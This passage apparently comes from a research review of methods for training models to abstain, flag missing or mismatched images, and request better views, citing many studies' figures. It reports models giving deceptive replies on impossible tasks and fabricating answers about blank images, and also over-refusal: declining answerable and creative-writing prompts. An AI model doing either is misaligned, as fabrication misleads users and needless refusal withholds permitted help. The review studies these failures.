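R-Tuning needs questions with an answer key. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, instead added a signal to pretraining, where there are no questions to mark. They gave existing models a new token that means "I don't know" and continued pretraining them on ordinary text. Whenever the token a model thought most likely was not the one that came next, part of the training target moved from the correct token to the new one. The share that moved was

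λ = ½ × (1 − P(correct token) / P(most likely token)).

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 50% and "France" 30%. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the target becomes 80% "France" and 20% "I don't know". If the model had given "France" only 5%, λ would be 0.45. If "France" had been the most likely token, λ would be zero, and an extra penalty would push the probability of "I don't know" toward zero.

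The targets depend on the model's current predictions, so nobody has to write labels and the targets can't go out of date. But a model can predict the wrong word without lacking any knowledge. After "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "window", and no amount of knowledge would settle which. The formula treats this case the same way as not knowing a capital city.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B in this way on about a billion tokens from the Pile, then had it complete factual sentences. On TriviaQA, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and the model still answered 52.0% of all questions correctly. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, accuracy on attempted answers rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but correct answers as a share of all questions fell from 35.5% to 20.5%, a loss of more than two fifths. Training on the same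 text without the new token barely changed the scores, so the gains came from the token and its training objective. In the two smallest models tested, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, the number of correct answers collapsed.

A method that required no training did nearly as well on PopQA. The researchers generated several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and accepted an answer only if its group contained more than half of the answers. This gave 68.7% accuracy on attempted questions and 20.4% on all questions. The original model therefore already contained much of the information it needed, and training mainly let it express that information in a single reply.

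This experiment is one of the closest to the remedy the scarcity hypothesis suggests, since it adds signs of ignorance to pretraining. But Cohen and colleagues placed those signs where the model was wrong. Human admissions appear where the writer was ignorant, so adding more human admissions might not have the same effect.

### Familiar subjects and false answers

A model can learn when to abstain and still miss an entire type of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of hallucination. An unassociated hallucination has little to do with anything the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in Portland. A model may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together, which the paper calls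 an associated hallucination.

To sort LLaMA-3-8B's errors, researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Of 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated.

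They argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. A probe on the last token separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but only 0.69 for associated ones. The researchers acknowledge that their sorting method builds in some similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers. But they found the same pattern when they corrupted the model's activations at the name and at the last token, which the sorting had not involved.

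They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with the answers replaced by stock admissions of not knowing, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new questions, the model abstained on 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had previously answered correctly. So the training had not taught it to tell associated hallucinations from correct answers. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised abstention on that type to only 33%.

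The model had learned to abstain selectively, doing so nearly three times as often on unassociated hallucinations as on questions it could answer. But it seems to have learned to decline when it associates little with the name, whereas it would be useful to decline when the answer is likely to be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy, a familiar name, fits this pattern. Such errors matter because people often ask about well-known subjects. For the most popular subjects in the study, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations.

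The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Each comes from 200 questions, and the researchers counted an abstention only if it matched one of ten templates, so they would have missed any that were worded differently. The line between the two types of error is also a threshold on a continuous scale.

### When the instruction disappears

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two models by rewarding their own answers. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. Guessing therefore scored higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. The training data also included maths problems, a quarter of which were deliberately unanswerable.

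In the version that rewarded only the final answer, Qwen3-4B's score for recognising unanswerable maths problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, so it gained more right answers than it lost by abstaining unnecessarily. On SimpleQA, which is much harder, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

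In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable, and half did not. When the researchers tested the model only on prompts without this instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

This result is surprising because the model had seen so many training prompts without the instruction. It may have learned to treat the instruction as the cue for abstaining, much as Šekrst's models talked like an AI only when the chat markers were present. The brief account of the experiment doesn't explain how the researchers rewarded replies to prompts without the instruction. If they rewarded abstaining less on those prompts, the model learned what they trained it to do. Either way, a high rate of abstention can depend on a cue that has nothing to do with what the model knows. Wang and colleagues recommend that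 developers put the instruction in the system prompt. That may work for a chatbot, but such an instruction can also increase false abstention, as it did in Kamalov's dementia reports.

The unanswerable maths problems came from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), which offers better evidence that abstention can transfer. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning could make models abstain on unanswerable questions over 80% less often. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost abstention, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to other maths problems and to factual questions. A maths problem with a missing number has little in common with a question about a person's birthplace, so memorising which topics to abstain on can't easily explain this. Testing on prompts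 that never mention abstaining would show whether the improvement depends on an instruction to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the damage from such training is widespread. The researchers tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

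### The same number of admissions, different behaviour

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tests almost directly whether the number of admissions in the training data is what matters. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-4B on three versions of a dataset, each with 302 examples in which the assistant declined to answer and 1,777 in which it answered. The versions differed in whether the base model already knew the factual claims in those 1,777 answers.

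To find out what the base model knew, the researchers had another model turn each claim into five questions, and the base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. They then asked the fine-tuned models for 500 biographies and descriptions of 500 other subjects.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Other descriptions declined | Claims in biographies that were supported |
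|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 45 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 22 | 39.1% |

Every version of the training data contained the same 302 refusals, but the number of biographies the model declined to write ranged from 4 to 214. Other answers that contained facts the model didn't know apparently taught it to guess, which outweighed the examples of declining. The confident answers in human text may therefore matter at least as much as the missing admissions emphasized in the hypothesis. However, the comparison didn't control for answer length. Answers with only known claims averaged 16.5 claims, compared with 12.6 in the version with no known claims.

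The full method also made the model abstain more often on answerable questions. The researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on three test sets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one set, the unanswerable questions were real questions with a noun replaced by an invented word. Abstention on those rose from 50.7% to 79.1%, but the published figures imply that abstention on the answerable questions in the same set also rose, from about 24% to 47%. Abstention on answerable questions roughly doubled in the other two sets as well. Overall accuracy in deciding whether to answer rose by 2.6 and 3.8 percentage points on two sets and fell by 1.8 on the third, so the model had mostly become more cautious and was little better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

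The model also declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the 30 were creative-writing tasks, where not knowing a fact is rarely a reason to decline.

### Which kinds of training transfer

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), An and Xu compared several training methods on new kinds of question. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel alone and tested it on three other datasets. In their own method, the model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". Software then groups the answers by meaning. A "sure" answer earns a reward if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and an "unsure" answer earns one if its group contains fewer.

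Suppose the model says seven times that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and three times that Jane Austen did. It should mark the seven answers "sure" and the three "unsure", whereas R-Tuning would give the whole question a single label. But if the model says Jane Austen all ten times, this reward encourages it to mark a wrong answer "sure". An and Xu added a separate reward for correct answers to counter this.

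The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, with "unsure" counted as abstention.

| Test set | Before training | R-Tuning | An and Xu's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

On the new datasets, the model lost well over half of its right answers after R-Tuning. It kept far more of them when trained with the rewards, and its scores for abstaining on questions it couldn't answer were slightly to clearly higher. But the reward-trained model still lost about two fifths of its right answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

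Another comparison in the same study bears on Schulman's and Goldberg's claim that written examples are not enough. An and Xu trained two more models on the same data, with questions labelled by how much the model's sampled answers disagreed. One learned from written examples and answered 24.0% of TriviaQA and 9.2% of SciQ correctly. The other learned from rewards and answered 47.3% and 46.4% correctly, with abstention scores at least as good. Since the labels were the same, the advantage probably came from learning through rewards.

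The choice of training questions seems to matter as well. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model but trained it on TriviaQA, which is more varied than ParaRel. On SciQ, the model scored 69.9 out of 100 for keeping its right answers, compared with 32.1 in An and Xu's study. The comparison is rough because the two studies graded answers differently, but a narrow set of training questions may explain part of R-Tuning's collapse.

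Their own method deals with lucky guesses. They trained a linear probe to separate questions the model had answered correctly from those it had missed. The probe was little better than chance near the dividing line, so they kept only the quarter of questions farthest from it. This raised a combined score for keeping right answers and abstaining on the rest from 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA and from 63.5 to 68.3 on SciQ.

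They also varied the share of "I don't know" targets in a training set of 20,000 examples. Raising the share reduced both wrong and right answers, and they concluded that this kind of training can't eliminate hallucination and false abstention together. Even when they gave the model a passage that contained the answer, one version of their method cut right answers from 71.2% to 55.8% while cutting wrong answers from 28.8% to 9.2%.

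### Weighting examples by what the model knows

A developer can also keep the doubtful examples but give them less weight. In the knowledge-weighted fine-tuning described in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, the model answers each training question five times. If k of the five answers are right, the example has a weight of (k + 1)/6 in the loss, so weights range from one sixth when every answer is wrong to one when every answer is right. The training target ends with an "I don't know" marker, placed after the correct answer, only if all five answers are wrong.

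The table compares this method with R-Tuning on the test portions of the three datasets used for training. HaluEval contains general questions and MedQA contains medical ones.

| Test set | Wrong answers marked "I don't know": R-Tuning | Wrong answers marked: weighted | Right answers marked "I don't know": R-Tuning | Right answers marked: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 89.5% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 11.4% |
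| MedQA | 89.6% | 51.1% | 75.3% | 21.6% |
| SciQ | 73.7% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 3.7% |

Weighting greatly reduced false alarms. On two test sets from outside the training data, the model marked 17–20% of right answers, compared with 71–73% for R-Tuning. But it also left many more wrong answers unmarked, and on SciQ it marked fewer than a quarter of them. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using the marker less often.

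Careful labelling seems to have reduced false alarms more than weighting did. A version with the same labels but equal weights marked 22.3% of right answers on HaluEval, compared with 50.2% for R-Tuning. Adding the weights lowered the share from 22.3% to 11.4%.

The position of the marker also mattered. When the researchers replaced the whole answer with "I don't know" instead of adding it after the answer, accuracy on MedQA fell from 18.5% to 7.5%. Writing an answer first may help the model judge whether it knows the answer. But a full answer followed by "I don't know" confuses readers, so software would have to decide whether to show the answer.

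### Telling a learned phrase from a learned rule

To test whether a model has learned to recognize when it lacks a fact, researchers should ask for the same fact in several forms, with and without an instruction that permits abstaining. A model trained on the four questions at the start might decline to answer "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" but wrongly credit the novel to Jane Austen when asked for an essay on Victorian novels. It would have learned only how to respond to a short question. Wang and colleagues' model failed when the instruction was missing.

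Testing a model on new domains is a harder test, but only if researchers also report how many questions it still answers correctly. A model trained on questions about novels may abstain on nearly every question about rivers because the questions look unfamiliar. Its wrong answers will then fall even though it hasn't learned to tell which questions about rivers it can answer correctly.

To catch this, each unanswerable question needs an answerable partner with similar wording. "How long does a Leogoteo live?" could be paired with "How long does an axolotl live?" The model should also have answered the partner correctly before training, because a model that never learned how long axolotls live is right to abstain. An and Xu used this standard when they defined known questions by the original model's answers.

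Scoring also has to depend on what a reply means. Matching replies to templates misses abstentions such as "I have no record of her birthplace", while searching for a phrase can count an answer as an abstention. An and colleagues counted every reply that contained "I don't know" as an abstention, which would include "I don't know why people confuse them, but it was George Eliot." A second model or a human reader could classify both replies correctly, although researchers should check the model's classifications against a person's.

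Researchers can also keep the question the same and add the missing fact to the prompt. If the small model still says "I don't know" after reading that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, it is reacting to the question rather than to a gap in its knowledge. A test of knowledge-weighted fine-tuning added relevant passages to the prompts in this way. The share of right answers marked "I don't know" fell from 11.4% to 3.5% on HaluEval and from 3.7% to 1.4% on SciQ, so the marker responded to the information available. On HaluEval, however, the share of markers attached to wrong answers also fell, from 92.1% to 68.6%. This was partly to be expected, because a model given the passage makes fewer mistakes to mark.

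## Training models to report missing or unreadable inputs

The same set of examples can teach any model to report a missing photo, because "I see no photo" is the right reply whatever the model knows. By contrast, before teaching a model to say it doesn't know who wrote *Middlemarch*, a developer has to find out whether it knows.

The labels are less certain when a photo is present but unsuitable. If the developer swaps in a photo of someone else's mole, the model can still report whether the border is irregular, but its answer describes the wrong patient.

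### One question with four images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used labels of this kind. The researchers paired each of 3,000 questions with four different images, making 12,000 training examples. The questions came from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The table applies their scheme to a question about a mole.

| Image shown with "Is the border of this mole irregular?" | Reply the model learns to give |
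|---|---|
| The right photo | The correct answer |
| A black rectangle | A sentence saying it can't answer because the image is blank |
| A wrong image from the same domain, such as another skin photo | A sentence saying the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
| An image from another domain, such as an invoice | The same sentence as for the other skin photo |

All four versions count equally in the loss:

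L = −¼ [log p(a | q, v) + log p(d₁ | q, blank) + log p(d₂ | q, same domain) + log p(d₂ | q, other domain)],

where q is the question, v the right image, a the correct answer, and d₁ and d₂ the two sentences that decline.

This makes the penalty for ignoring the image much larger. In the earlier example, a model that could predict the answer from the question 90% of the time lost only 0.469 bits by ignoring the image. With four versions, it also has to guess which kind of reply is correct. The correct reply is the answer a quarter of the time, d₁ a quarter of the time and d₂ half the time, which adds 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The total penalty is 1.5 + ¼ × 0.469, or about 1.6 bits per example.

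The researchers first trained the part of the model that passes image information to the language component, so that it matched each question to the right image. They then trained only a small set of weights added to the language component. The first stage contributed little. In an early version of the study, the mirage rate was 9.4% with that stage and 9.7% without it. On its own, the first stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

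### Fewer mirages and more false abstention

The researchers ran the full recipe 15 times on ten open-weight models, then tested each on 1,000 new questions, again with four images per question. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using captions of the images. It counted a reply to a blank or wrong image as a mirage unless the reply pointed out the problem or described what the image really showed. The mirage rate fell in every run, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after.

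The table gives averages over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image and type of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another domain: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same domain: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: false abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognise a black rectangle without reading the question, but to reject the wrong chest X-ray it has to compare the question with details of the image. In all 15 runs, the trained models did best on blank images and worst on wrong images from the same domain. This weakness is serious in a hospital, where a mix-up would usually involve two scans of the same type.

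The judge seems to have overestimated how often the models produced mirages. Two people labelled 420 replies without knowing which version of the model had written them. Their labels implied mirage rates of 39.4% for the original Qwen model and 11.8% for one trained version, compared with the judge's 44.8% and 13.9%. The labellers also found the same-domain images hardest to judge, disagreeing about 46 of 140 replies.

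False abstention varied widely between runs. The four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, yet the share of questions they declined when shown the right image ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 6.2% of such questions and another declined 44.3%. The second run produced fewer mirages (2.9%, compared with 13.5%) but also answered fewer questions correctly (35.9%, compared with 49.6%).

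Much of this variation came from how readily each model declined. In one Qwen run, the researchers lowered the score of the token that begins a refusal, which cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they adjusted two runs to the same false abstention rate, the mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, down from 8.1. The two runs had apparently learned to recognise unsuitable images about equally well, and a developer could choose the balance between the two errors after training.

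The training also carried over to new subjects. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on intact questions barely changed. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The mirage rate on the excluded domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after training on all ten. A model that had only memorised which subjects to decline would have done much worse. But MMStar's altered questions also used black rectangles and swapped images, so these results don't show how the models would handle other faults, such as a failed upload.

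### Why refusals alone did not work

To find out which training examples mattered, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections and tested each version on 500 questions. To test the remedy claim especially closely, they trained one version to give the same refusal sentence in response to unanswerable text questions, with the correct image left in place.

| Training examples | Mirages: black rectangle | Mirages: same domain | Mirages: other domain | Mirages: all three | False abstention |
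|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Right images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Right images and blanks | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Right images and same-domain wrong images | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Right images and other-domain images | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 41.1% | 2.8% |
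| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Training on refusals of unanswerable questions produced a mirage rate of 77.3%, well above the original model's 44.7%. Two more runs gave similar results. The refusals probably helped a little, since training on correct images alone produced a rate of 96.4%. But the model still seldom used the refusal sentence when the image was blank or wrong, even though it had learned the sentence thoroughly. Training on LRV-Instruction, an existing dataset with a similar design that teaches models to reject false claims about images they can see, gave a similar rate of 73.9%.

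Pairing the refusal with an unsuitable image mattered, while the wording of the refusal made little difference. Using one sentence for all three kinds of unsuitable image gave a mirage rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.1% for two sentences. Choosing the wrong images at random gave 5.8%.

The 96.4% result after training on right images alone is some of the best evidence that a dataset's contents can cause mirages. The researchers changed only the training examples, and a model that had often noticed unsuitable images almost stopped reporting them. This supports the concern about datasets whose builders removed every unanswerable question. However, many of the correct answers were a single word or letter, so the model may have learned to reply briefly, leaving no room to mention a problem. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much the scarcity of admissions in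 pretraining text contributes.

Learning to report one kind of problem did not always help with another. A model trained on blanks reported every black rectangle but still produced mirages on 91.6% of wrong images. Training on wrong images from the same domain carried over well to images from other domains, but the model still invented answers for 62.4% of blanks. Pfau expected each ability to need its own correction, and here even two faults within vision needed separate examples.

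These results also suggest that the questions about erased objects in *Certainly Uncertain*, the synthetic dataset by Chandu and colleagues, should be most useful against mirages, because erasing the object from the image changes the correct reply. The dataset's unanswerable questions written from captions more closely resemble the refusals that failed in the Qwen experiment. Training separate models on the two types of question would test this.

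#### Alternatives to retraining

A prompt can also reduce mirages. When the researchers told the original Qwen model to abstain if necessary, its mirage rate fell to 7.0%, but it also declined 38.0% of questions shown with the right image. Asking it to decide first whether the image supported the question cut the mirage rate to 0.8% but raised false abstention to 71.4%. The model could already decline to answer, but it often did so even when it had the right image.

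Another option is a separate program that checks the image before the model answers. One such check, using a model called SigLIP that scores how well an image matches a text, reduced mirages to 6.0% with 25.8% false abstention. This was about as good as a trained model's 6.0% and 29.2%. The trained model answered more questions correctly (45.4% compared with 38.4%), partly because a check can discard answers but can't improve them. Training had a clearer advantage on other models. At equal rates of false abstention, it produced fewer mirages than the SigLIP check in nine of 13 comparisons and more in one.

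### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI applied a similar idea to a commercial model when it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on three kinds of impossible task: coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access, tasks that required browsing tools OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors, and requests from which it had removed something important, such as an image.

The table compares GPT-5 with o3. The AbstentionBench row gives the share of questions on which the model should have abstained but didn't.

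| Test | o3 failures | GPT-5 failures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The three largest reductions came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of problems, such as false premises. We would expect this pattern if the rewards taught GPT-5 to recognise particular kinds of obstacle but did less to improve its general ability to judge when it can't answer.

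But other explanations are possible. Recognising a false premise may be harder than noticing a missing chart. The tests also count different errors, since the first three measure deceptive replies and AbstentionBench measures missed abstentions. To isolate the effect of the rewards, OpenAI would have to compare versions of GPT-5 trained with and without them but otherwise identical. The published figures also don't show how often GPT-5 declined when it had everything it needed.

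#### The problem returned in GPT-5.2

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much worse results for GPT-5.2 on chart questions with missing images. This time OpenAI measured whether the model attempted an answer, so the figures may not be comparable with GPT-5's 9%. It also grouped the questions by how strictly they specified the format of the reply.

| Deception test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
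|---|---|---|
| Missing images, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary user conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys this instruction can't report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction. But the rate also rose by about 20 percentage points on questions with lenient formats, so strict instructions can't explain the whole increase. GPT-5.1 received the same strict instructions and did no worse with them than without them.

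The Qwen experiment suggests that training can make a model more resistant to this kind of pressure. An instruction to answer directly doubled the original model's mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. "Only output an integer" may be a harder case, because it rules out replying "the image is blank", which a request for a direct answer still allows. Developers who need a number could avoid the conflict by defining a value that means "no chart received". The "isSolvable" field served a similar purpose in the maths test.

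GPT-5.2 improved in ordinary conversations but got worse when charts were missing. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary use, so a developer who tracked only the overall rate of deception could miss a sharp decline in how a model handles them. The deception section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) relies on replies regenerated from past user conversations and gives no separate figure for missing images. The health section reports that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking when information might be missing.

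OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The independent science test described earlier offers some support for this claim. In that test, GPT-6 Astra reported missing images more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in fewer than half of its replies.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* describes two sets of 500 prompts that Anthropic uses to test models, one for tools the model doesn't have and the other for missing inputs such as attachments. Claude Mythos Preview was honest on 84.8% of the tool prompts and on 93.8% of the missing-input prompts, the figure reported earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tools, at 89.5%, but slightly worse on missing inputs, at 91.8%. With 500 prompts in each set, the two-point difference on missing inputs could easily be chance.

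### Clear photos of unfamiliar things

A model can receive a clear photo and still lack the knowledge to answer a question about it. If a user asks who designed the bridge in a photo, the model may see every arch but not recognise the bridge. The right reply then depends on what the model knows, as it does for questions without images.

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one model to select clear photos with questions that required outside knowledge, then had another, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answer each question ten times. They counted a question as known if at least seven answers were correct. The training data ranked the correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above one of LLaVA's own wrong answers for unknown ones.

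By this standard, 40% of the test questions were unknown. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, with both columns given as shares of all test questions. ORPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Training | Answered correctly | Declined an unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% |
| Written examples | 34.4% | 32.7% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% |

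Training on written examples produced more than twice as many justified refusals as ORPO, but the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers. ORPO preserved the correct answers, but the model still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Developers face a similar tradeoff with text-only questions.

Song and colleagues also report that this training carried over to the blurred and badly framed photos in VizWiz. After training on written examples, the model declined 95.6% of unanswerable VizWiz questions, compared with 84.3% with prompting alone. But this test, like R-Tuning's, included no answerable questions, so it could not measure unnecessary refusals.

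They argue that the model learned the limits of its knowledge rather than merely memorising a refusal. Their evidence is the perplexity of "I don't know", which after ORPO was 1.89 on unknown questions and 2.14 on known ones. Before training, the figures were 2.22 and 2.42, so the phrase was already slightly more likely when the model lacked the answer. Training widened the difference a little, but also made the phrase more likely on questions the model could answer.

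The Qwen experiment offers better evidence about blur because the researchers varied the quality of the same images. They trained one version of the model on the four kinds of image, without the preliminary stage, and then tested it on increasingly blurred versions of the right images. Its refusal rate rose from 22.2% to 74.8%, although it had not been trained to report blur. Some of these refusals may have been unnecessary. To find out, researchers would need to test which questions the original model could still answer reliably at each level of blur.

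### Asking for a better view

A person who can't make out a photo can often ask for another. "The label is cut off on the left, so please move the camera" is more useful than "I can't read the label", especially to somebody who can't see the photo. A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues (not the team that created LLaVA) explored whether models could give visually impaired people such directions. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *ProactiveBench* that the study covered only one kind of suggestion and didn't measure whether following the advice helped.

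De Min and colleagues built a test in which a model can ask for a better image and receive one. In one task, blocks hide an object that the model has to name. The model can choose one of four names, abstain, or ask somebody to move the blocks, in which case it receives a new image showing more of the object. In other tasks, it can request a sharper image, a different camera angle or more detail in a sketch. Abstaining ends the task and counts as a failure, so a model that says it can't see the object scores no better than one that guesses wrong.

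The 22 models tested rarely asked for help. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* gives average scores of 79.8% when the models saw a clear view from the start and 17.5% when they had to request one. For objects behind blocks, the scores were 98.3% and 8.2%. The researchers had removed items that models often guessed correctly from the first image, which makes the gap larger than it would be on an unfiltered set. But the models could recognise most of the objects once the blocks were out of the way.

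Some models that asked for help seemed not to understand what they were asking for. When the researchers replaced the useful suggestions with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video for an image that was a sketch, one LLaVA-NeXT model chose a suggestion more often, 49% of the time instead of 37%. Counting requests for help would therefore overstate how often a model recognises what is missing, as would counting refusals.

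#### Making help worth less than an answer

De Min and colleagues then trained two small models with reinforcement learning on about 27,000 examples, giving a larger reward for a correct answer than for a useful request for help. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a request earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model with a 30% chance of naming the object earns more on average by asking, while one with an 80% chance earns more by answering. If a request also earned 1 point, asking would earn at least as much as answering, however clear the image was.

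When the researchers rewarded asking for help as much as answering correctly, the model asked for help continually and its accuracy fell to 5.4%. When they rewarded correct answers more, the two trained models scored 37.4% and 38.6%, ahead of all 22 models in the original test, the best of which, o4-mini, had scored 34.0%.

The behavior also carried over to tasks outside the training data. On one task, where the model has to request an earlier or later video frame to identify an object or action, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 12.4% to 55.6%. The trained models still scored far lower when they had to request a clear view (40.7%) than when they had one from the start (75.1%).
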